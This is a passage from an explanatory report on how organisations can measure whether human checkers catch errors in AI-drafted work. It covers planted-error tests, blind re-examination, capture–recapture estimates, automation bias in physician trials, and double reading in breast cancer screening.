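If people checking written work behave like people searching images, d will fall as the AI gets better. Suppose a new version of the AI cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and the checker misses errors at the rates in the table for people who couldn't correct their answers. With the old version, 1,000 reports contain 100 errors and the checker misses 19. With the new version, they contain 20 errors and the checker misses about six. Fewer errors reach the client, but that number falls only by a factor of about three, while errors in the drafts fall by a factor of five. A manager who measured d only under the old version would expect the checker to miss about four errors with the new one, rather than six.

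False alarms also fell in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The earlier warning that checking can add more errors than it removes when the AI is very accurate was based on a fixed false correction rate, f, of 1%. If f instead drops to 0.06%, as it did for the rarest targets, a full check of a batch with 2% errors still removes about two-thirds of them.

However, f may rise when the checker has to judge borderline cases. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale and weren't told whether their answers were right. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they had previously left out. A checker who rarely meets a serious error might similarly start treating clumsy wording as serious. Feedback seems to determine which way people shift. People who are told after each answer whether it was correct see that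 "nothing wrong" is nearly always right and become more reluctant to report a target.

Most people who check documents get no such feedback, so d may fall less for them than it did in the laboratory. These experiments also used images and simple displays, and comparing a report with a client's file is a slower task. The results are a good reason to measure d again whenever the AI improves, but a team can't use them to predict the new value.

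### Measuring detection with planted errors

A team can measure its own d by planting errors in real work. Someone other than the checker changes a figure or deletes a sentence in some of the reports, keeps a list of the changes, and counts how many the checker catches. That person must restore the originals before anyone uses the reports. If d is around 70%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 planted errors.

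Planting errors may also distort the measurement by making the checker more alert. If the real error rate is 1%, planting 80 errors in 8,000 reports doubles the number the checker sees. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their cases so slowly that they barely changed how often the radiologists saw cancer.

Alternatively, a team can use the extra alertness deliberately. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. During part of the task, the researchers added displays with known answers and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T. This helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Airport security already uses a similar system, which inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and tells the screener if they caught it. In the United States, screeners whose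 monthly performance falls below a set standard must take further training.

The benefit may not extend to errors unlike the planted ones. When the students searched for both T and O, their detection improved more for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. A team that plants only wrong dates may therefore make its checkers better at finding wrong dates but not other errors.

Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, met this problem when testing AI systems that review research papers. The first planted errors were too basic to show any difference between the systems. Litvak then planted 100 subtler errors in ten psychology papers, many of them made by deleting necessary information. The best system caught 71, and all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. The measured rate depended heavily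 on which errors Litvak planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, where almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

There is less evidence on how well people find natural errors, because nobody has a complete list of them. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. That is lower than the quarter to a third typical for planted errors, but the comparison is weak because reporting deficiencies are a different kind of fault. A team can make its test more realistic by reusing real errors found through complaints or audits, though errors that nobody ever notices may be harder to find than these.

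### Re-examining approved work

In a blind re-examination, a second person checks a random sample of the reports that the first checker approved, without seeing the first verdict. This tests the first checker on natural errors. Suppose the first checker catches 35 errors in 1,000 reports, raises no false alarms and approves the other 965. The second checker reads 200 of the approved reports and finds three errors. That rate of 1.5% suggests that about 14 errors remain among the 965, so the first checker caught 35 of about 49 errors, and d is about 71%.

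The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three errors. The exact 95% interval for three in 200 is about 0.3% to 4.3%, so 3 to 42 errors could remain, and d could be anywhere from 46% to 92%. The estimate is also too favourable to the first checker because it assumes the second misses nothing. If the second checker also catches only about 70% of errors, the approved reports contain about 21 errors and the first checker's d is closer to 63%.

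The second checker should not know that a colleague has already approved the reports. Someone who expects clean work may search less carefully, and errors are also rarer in approved work than in the original batch. Mixing in reports that the first checker rejected, with the corrections removed, helps with both problems.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population that they can't count in full. The method can also estimate the number of errors in a set of reports, if two people check the reports separately and then compare the errors they found. Breast-screening services often have two people read each mammogram, but an office can use the method on a single batch of reports.

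Suppose Anna finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Ben has found 18 of Anna's 30, which suggests that he catches 60% of errors. If his 24 are 60% of the total, the total is 40. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together they have found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. Anna found 18 of the 24 errors Ben found, which gives her a detection rate of 75%. Ben's rate is 60%, since he found 18 of Anna's 30. With counts this small, the 95% range for the total runs from the 36 already found to about 45.

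The estimate of 40 assumes that an error Anna missed is no harder for Ben to find than one she caught. This assumption fails if some errors are hard for both of them to find. Suppose the batch actually contains 50 errors, and ten of them concern income that appears nowhere in the clients' files. Neither Anna nor Ben can see these ten, so their lists and the estimate stay the same. They believe four errors remain when there are actually 14.

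Errors that are merely hard to find can also distort the result. Suppose a batch has 30 obvious errors, which each checker has a 90% chance of catching, and 30 subtle ones, which each has a 20% chance of catching. On average, each checker finds 33 errors, and about 25.5 of these are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 43 instead of 60. Together the checkers have found about 40, so it seems that only two or three errors remain, when nearly 20 do. This happens even if neither checker influences the other, because both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

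Experiments on visual search show when this is likely. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants saw the same displays twice. When the targets in a display differed in visibility, people missed the same one both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that in a simple search for a T among Ls, missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again. Capture–recapture should therefore work best when the errors are about equally hard to find, which is unlikely in a batch that contains both typing mistakes and missing facts.

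Two runs of the same AI model make an especially poor pair of checkers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by one model together found about 43% of them, or 64 errors, while a review by that model and one by a different model together found about 57%. Both of the same-model reviews caught 52% of the errors that pair found. Putting the same-model averages into the capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of about 70 errors, less than half the real number.

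The estimate can also be too high. If Anna concentrates on dates and Ben on money, their lists will overlap less than their detection rates imply, and the estimate will include errors that don't exist. False alarms that appear on only one list have the same effect. The team should give both checkers the same instructions and confirm each reported error before counting it.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

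All of these methods need a way to tell whether something is an error, which exists for dates but not for many judgments. Even in scientific peer review, experts reading the same manuscript agree only weakly on its quality, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this kind of disagreement while building a test of whether AI models can judge plans for AI safety research. They had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others. The scores show which of any two proposals a researcher preferred.

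Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgments that a researcher had revised after discussion and was strongly confident in. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments of this kind in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with an expert's preference.

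They estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. For each proposal, they randomly picked the score of one of two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, then checked whether the labeller had preferred the higher-scoring proposal in each pair. Agreement rises to 83% when counting only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. The researchers selected all 92 pairs for being clear-cut, so agreement on ordinary proposals would probably be lower.

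A simple model shows how this limits any check of such work. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labeller and a second expert each pick it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 77% therefore implies that a is about 87%. Even a perfect checker would then match the labels only about 87% of the time, and would appear to be wrong the other 13%. At the original agreement rate of 53%, a is only about 62%. If the experts share a bias, they will sometimes agree on the wrong answer, so they may be right less often than these figures suggest.

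More careful checking could have settled some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. Rereading the proposal wouldn't resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, practicality and novelty.

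The same document can contain both kinds of question. In a benefit report, a checker can show that an income figure is wrong by pointing to the pay slip. But qualified assessors may disagree about whether the client is fit for some kinds of work, so the organisation can't honestly quote an error rate for that judgement. It can report how often a second assessor who hadn't seen the first conclusion reached the same one.

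## How does an AI's answer change the judgment of the person checking it?

Someone checking an AI's draft has usually seen its answer, unlike the peer reviewers and developers who searched for planted errors. Seeing the answer can change what the checker looks at and concludes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer instead of looking for evidence oneself, lowers the detection rate, d. People can also distrust an AI too much, which raises the false correction rate, f.

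### How automation bias works

Suppose a caseworker must decide how many hours of home care a client needs each week. The client's file supports 20 hours, but the AI's draft recommends 10.

The draft may lead the caseworker to read less of the file. Without it, they would have to read most of the file to reach a figure, but now they can stop at the first page that seems to fit ten hours. *Black Box Warning* quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are reportedly most prone to this when a machine calls a case normal. They are least likely to catch errors when they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift and the system has generally been reliable.

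Even a caseworker who reads the whole file can anchor on the draft's figure and adjust it too little. They might see that the client needs more than the draft's 10 hours but settle on 14, which is still too few.

People also discount evidence that contradicts the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated imaginary patients whom an AI had classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The classification was wrong, because the treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and for neither in another. Physicians could see who recovered, but in both experiments most still judged the treatment more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. In DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), lead author Viñas attributes this partly to a "causal illusion", a mistaken belief that one event causes another.

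The physicians also gave the treatment more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, which can itself produce misleading evidence. Suppose 60% of patients recover with or without treatment, and a physician treats 40 of 50 patients in one group and 20 of 50 in the other. The physician will see about 24 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 12 in the second. The treatment will seem to work better for the first group unless the physician notices that 60% of the untreated patients recovered too.

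### Missing an error and adopting one

*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, which covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system didn't detect it, as when a physician doesn't notice that an AI-drafted note leaves out an allergy. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as prescribing the wrong dose because the draft recommends it.

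The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared prescribing with and without software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than those without it. They apparently took the lack of a warning to mean the prescription was safe.

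Automation bias doesn't necessarily make a system harmful overall. If those two percentages held in everyday use, the software would reduce errors as long as it was right more than about 60% of the time. But the overall error rate is a poor measure of how well people catch the software's mistakes, which is the checker's job.

Incorrect statements and omissions also require different checks. A physician can find a wrong dose by comparing each statement in the note with the patient's record. To find a missing allergy, the physician has to start from the record and check that the note includes everything important.

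### Rejecting correct answers

People also reject AI answers that are right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and with a language model's help, and the help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, when a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician rejected the model's answer 35.7% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician accepted the wrong answer 35.4% of the time.

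These rates can make a checked batch worse than an unchecked one. For example, an AI might reach the wrong conclusion in 5% of 1,000 reports, while a checker working alone would do so in 10%, with the two making their mistakes independently.

| Checker alone | AI | Reports | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 45 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 34 |
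| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **55** |

The final error rate is 5.5%, well below the checker's own 10% but slightly above the AI's 5%. This checker corrects 58% of the AI's errors (d) but introduces errors into 3.6% of the reports the AI got right (f). Those introduced errors make up most of the final errors.

A JAMA essay published in August 2026, which Medical Economics summarises, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it generally also beats the two working together. A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues fits this pattern. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's median scores on diagnostic cases as 92% for the language model alone and 74% for physicians using conventional resources. Giving physicians access to the model didn't significantly improve their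 scores. Inexperience in writing prompts may be one reason. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* suggests another reason is that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. If both judgments rest on the same image, a blurred patch may have caused the same error in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Information about the patient's context improved the radiologists' performance. A person is therefore more likely to improve on a strong AI when they have information that the AI lacks.

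### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, measured how much wrong AI answers harm physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 received the recommendations unmodified.

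Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they awarded points in each case for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final choice and sensible next steps. The group with unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's final diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

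The average scores differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the trial's headline result is an adjusted difference of 14.0, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. An adjusted difference estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. The statistical models used for this commonly account for differences in experience or in the difficulty of the cases each person completed. Adjustment widened the gap here, which would happen if, by chance, the group with planted errors had stronger physicians or easier cases. It also widened the gap in correct final diagnoses, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

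The 14-point loss understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on a single case, because it is an average across all six cases and only three had planted errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per faulty case.

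The training clearly didn't make the physicians immune. It may still have helped, but finding out would require a group without training.

### Would a human's wrong answer do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who receives a false laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion will also diagnose less accurately, and nobody would call that automation bias. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show whether the errors had a different effect because they came from an AI.

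A third group could settle whether the source of the advice matters if it received the same planted errors labelled as a human colleague's advice. If its scores fell as far as those of the group with ChatGPT's errors, the source wouldn't matter. A fourth group with no advice would show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Similarly, the physicians who trusted a false classification of patients might have trusted one from a senior doctor just as much.

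A wrong answer that gets past checking does an organisation the same damage whatever the reason people believed it, but the reason matters when choosing a remedy. Teaching people about the weaknesses of language models won't help much if they would have believed the same statement from anyone.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told them at random that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. The mark was either too harsh, for a student who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one right and deserved 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so a teacher only had to count them. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the study measured how far it was from the fair one.

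| Version | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.386 | 1.586 | +0.302 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.942 | 1.818 | −0.120 (not significant) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The reported 22% difference is the adjusted difference, 0.302, divided by 1.386. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.2, or 14%. For lenient marks, the researchers found no significant difference, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.4, so the AI label could have had an effect in either direction.

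Teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark when the suggested mark came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from an AI, so most of the distance had nothing to do with the AI label. Leaving the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would have put them three points away. Some of the distance may be honest disagreement about what four right answers out of five deserve, but it is unclear how much, because no group graded the exercise without a suggested mark. Still, if physicians respond to wrong advice as these teachers did, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about most of the loss in Qazi's trial, and the AI label accounts for a smaller part.

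Why the label mattered only for harsh marks is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as able and responsible. But this explanation fits poorly with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after they had graded. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' intervals overlap. The results give no reason to assume that people comfortable with technology will check AI more strictly.

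### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

If the AI's answer acts as an anchor, one possible remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people can't accept the AI's answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argued that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes later results as mixed. It cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The methods worked particularly badly for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

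Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. The study was published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

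These figures show both kinds of misjudgment. When the AI was 90% reliable, a physician who always agreed with it would have been right 90% of the time, so physicians who scored 81% must have rejected some correct answers. When it was 0% reliable, physicians had to override it to be right, and they did so in a little over half the cases. It is uncertain how much the AI contributed to the remaining mistakes, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that last block.

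Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve the performance of the physicians who did so. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though with so few physicians that gap may be due to chance. The mismatched cues may also have made their first impressions less accurate, and committing to an answer early helps only if the answer is good. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that AI systems seldom fail so abruptly in practice.

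Other research suggests that seeing the AI's answer first does make people more deferential. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Some participants answered alone and then again with the AI's suggestion, while the others answered with the suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden.

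The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that also saw a language model's written explanation. However, showing the suggestion first made no significant difference to the final accuracy of lay people or physicians.

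The measure of deference is also crude. Each lay participant saw only two images that the AI got wrong, so anyone who would have misjudged both without the AI could count as deferential. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so many of them would have misdiagnosed the cases the AI got wrong anyway. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's account of the study, says the order matters almost as much as who is judging. That claim is too strong, because changing the order left final accuracy about the same.

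The physicians' low starting accuracy also weakens the finding that wrong suggestions barely affected them, because they had few correct answers to lose. Xu and colleagues report that medical students deferred more than physicians on the same task, which suggests that experience helps. But experience isn't complete protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions also misled very experienced radiologists reading mammograms.

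In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant, but on final diagnoses and next steps, seeing its analysis first gave a significant advantage of 8.9 points.

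More deference can raise average accuracy when the AI is usually right. Suppose showing the AI's answer first makes people switch to it in ten of every 100 cases where they would otherwise disagree, and the AI is right in eight of those ten. People then get six more cases right overall, but two more of the AI's errors get through. An organisation that wants the best average result might accept this. If it relies on people to catch the AI's errors, it should separately measure how well they do on cases where the AI is wrong. Everett and colleagues' trial doesn't measure this, because they planted no errors.

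The trial also found that physicians' answers can anchor the AI's. When physicians answered first, they gave their diagnoses to the AI along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% of cases when the AI went first. A checker who wants an independent opinion should therefore form a view first but keep it from the AI until the AI has answered.

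### Warnings and explanations

A warning can direct attention to particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had received AI training. Each physician evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The intervention told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, showed a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

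Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, according to the trial's abstract. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly as large as the loss in the first trial. The physicians received both parts together, so it's unclear from this result which one helped.

The traffic light showed physicians how three other models assessed the recommendation, so it was in effect a second check by AI as well as a reminder to think. It could work less well outside the trial, where errors are not planted, because other models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own than a planted one. If they did share it, the light would be green beside a wrong answer, and a physician might trust that answer more than they would have without the light.

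Explanations carry a similar risk because they can make people follow an AI more, whether or not it is right. Among the lay people judging moles, correct AI suggestions raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when shown with only a confidence score, and by 13.4 points when shown with a language model's written explanation. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 14.6 and 21.1 points respectively.

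How much an explanation helps people check an answer may matter more than how convincing it sounds. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The caseworker would struggle to check a fluent paragraph about why ten hours of care is enough without reading the file. A list of the pages that mention falls, medication and help from relatives would be easier to check, although the caseworker might not notice if the list left out a page.

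## What does a second reader add in radiology?

An organisation that doubts its checker can add another. Breast-screening services in much of Europe routinely use a second reader, and their records show how many cancers the first reader missed, how many of those the second caught, and how many both missed.

The British programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers each examine the images and decide whether to recall the woman, which here means calling her back for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, a step called arbitration. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied a trial at 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 a panel. Some centres also used arbitration when both readers wanted to recall the woman, to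 limit recalls.

### How screening services learn what readers missed

Further tests show which of the recalled women have cancer. Some of the women who were not recalled are also found to have cancer later, either because they develop symptoms before their next appointment (an interval cancer) or because the next round of screening finds it. The computer system stores each reader's decision, so researchers can check whether any reader had flagged these women. Few organisations could do the same for a document that somebody approved three years ago.

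The measured detection rate depends heavily on which later cancers count as misses. Cooper and colleagues counted interval cancers within three years as misses, and found that English screening detected about 82% of cancers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, also counted cancers found at the next screening, and by that measure two human readers with arbitration detected only 48%. The readers weren't necessarily worse, because many of the later cancers were probably too small to see at the time or hadn't started growing. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which reviewers who knew about an interval cancer could see it on the earlier mammogram in 20–25% of cases. A second reader can't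 find the cancers that even these reviewers couldn't see.

### Two checkers who miss the same things

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If one checker's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. But two checkers tend to miss the same difficult errors, as in the example of Anna and Ben. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors. If each has a miss rate of m, then:

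share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 20% and ρ = 0.5, the two checkers together miss 4% + 8%, or 12%, of errors. Out of every 100 errors, the first checker misses 20 and the second catches eight of those. The second checker finds 80% of errors when working alone, but only 40% of the ones the first checker missed.

Dutch data allow a rough estimate of ρ. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), 13 radiologists read 99,013 mammograms in pairs, without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. A further 162 women developed interval cancers within about two years, and six more cancers were found because the staff who took the mammograms were suspicious.

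The first readers therefore missed 250 of 866 known cancers, or 29%, and the second readers caught about a third of those 250. If the second readers also missed 29% of the cancers overall, ρ was about 0.54. But if only a quarter of the interval cancers were visible on the original images, and the rest are excluded, ρ falls to about 0.23.

In English data, ρ also depends on what counts as a miss. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports the decisions of pairs of readers who couldn't see each other's verdicts. Among women who had been screened before, doctors found cancer in 5,577 at that screening, at the next one or in between. Neither reader had recalled 2,464 of these women. If the readers' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about 1,344, so ρ was about 0.80. It falls to about 0.47 without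 the 2,117 cancers found only at the next screening, assuming that neither reader had recalled any of those women.

An organisation estimating how many errors remain should use the figure that includes invisible errors, because they do harm even though nobody could have seen them. If it is choosing between two second checkers, it should use the figure that leaves them out, since neither checker would find them.

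### More cancers and fewer recalls

The Dutch programme in Coolen's study recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, without arbitration. The second reader raised recalls from 3.0% to 3.6% of women, and 530 of the 612 extra recalls were false alarms. About one in five of the first reader's recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven of the recalls the second reader added.

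English centres avoid many of these extra recalls by arbitrating. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of decisions on 805,206 women. First readers flagged 4.76% of the women for recall, and the two readers between them flagged 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first readers alone had flagged. They still found more cancers than the first readers alone, because only the second reader had flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected (8.9%), or about one for every 1,280 second readings.

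These 627 cancers were smaller on average than the others (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm for invasive tumours) and less aggressive. A larger share had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused symptoms, so the number of women who benefited is lower than 627 by an unknown amount. The comparison with a single reader is also hypothetical, because radiologists might read differently without a colleague to catch what they miss, as Coolen and colleagues point out about their own study.

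A smaller study in Barcelona had mixed results. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, double reading found 148 cancers among 28,636 women and single reading found 137. The difference in cancers per woman screened wasn't significant, but with so few cancers, the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The difference in the share of known cancers detected was significant, at 94.8% with two readers and 87.8% with one. In the European Commission's guideline evidence, double reading detected 83% of cancers and single reading 75%, with slightly fewer false alarms for double reading, but the ranges around these estimates overlap widely.

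### What arbitration throws away

An arbitrator who dismisses false alarms will also dismiss some cancers. In Norway, two readers score each mammogram separately, and a consensus meeting discusses every case that either of them flags. Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 women there. Of 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697 (23%) had been flagged by only one reader, so many of them would have gone undetected without a second reader. But 117 of the 911 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) and 277 of the 2,016 cancers found at the next screening were in women whose mammograms a meeting had discussed and dismissed.

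The meetings dismissed 30,242 cases in all. Recalling all of those women would have meant about 77 recalls for each of these 394 later cancers, and the tests might have missed some of the cancers. Most of the dismissals were therefore reasonable, even though a dismissed woman was more than twice as likely to develop an interval cancer as a woman neither reader had flagged.

*Discrepant screening mammography assessments* (2015) measured the trade-off directly, using 84,927 Dutch mammograms. Some second readers could see the first reader's decision, and others were blinded to it. A third radiologist later arbitrated the disagreements so the study could compare the actual results with what arbitration would have produced.

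| Procedure | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, no arbitration | 3.4% | 22.3% | 83.2% |
| Blinded, arbitration | 2.2% | 31.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded, no arbitration | 2.8% | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded, arbitration | 2.3% | 27.5% | 72.7% |

Blinding the second reader was associated with a much higher detection rate, but arbitration would have erased that gain while reducing recalls. The study concluded that arbitration wasn't desirable in blinded reading. That conclusion depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer, and on how strict the arbitrator is.

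### Does the second reader copy the first?

A check is independent only if the second person doesn't see the first person's verdict, which blinding ensures, and doesn't share the first person's causes of error.

Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second readers using data on 1,119,191 women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, an unblinded second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so about 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not. Unblinded second readers therefore seem to have copied some of the first readers' decisions to recall, but not their decisions against it. At most centres, a copied recall sends the woman straight to further tests without arbitration, because the readers no longer disagree.

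The effect on women was small. After arbitration, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% when not. The share of cancers detected was almost the same, at 82.4% and 82.6%. Blinding may not explain all of the difference in false alarms, because first readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. The centres that blind may have better readers, although six centres that used both methods showed a similar pattern.

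Seniority also affects how often readers agree. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 cases read by 11 people in north-east Scotland. Second readers there start out blinded to the first opinion but can choose to look at it. They agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did than with those who had less. The records don't show who looked, but two people who form their opinions separately should agree equally often whichever of them reads first.

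The researchers found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected. This is weak reassurance, because some pairs had read only a little over a hundred cases together and the study didn't include interval cancers. Deferring to a senior colleague may also do little harm if the colleague is usually right. But it reduces what the second reading adds, and fewer disagreements reach the arbitrator.

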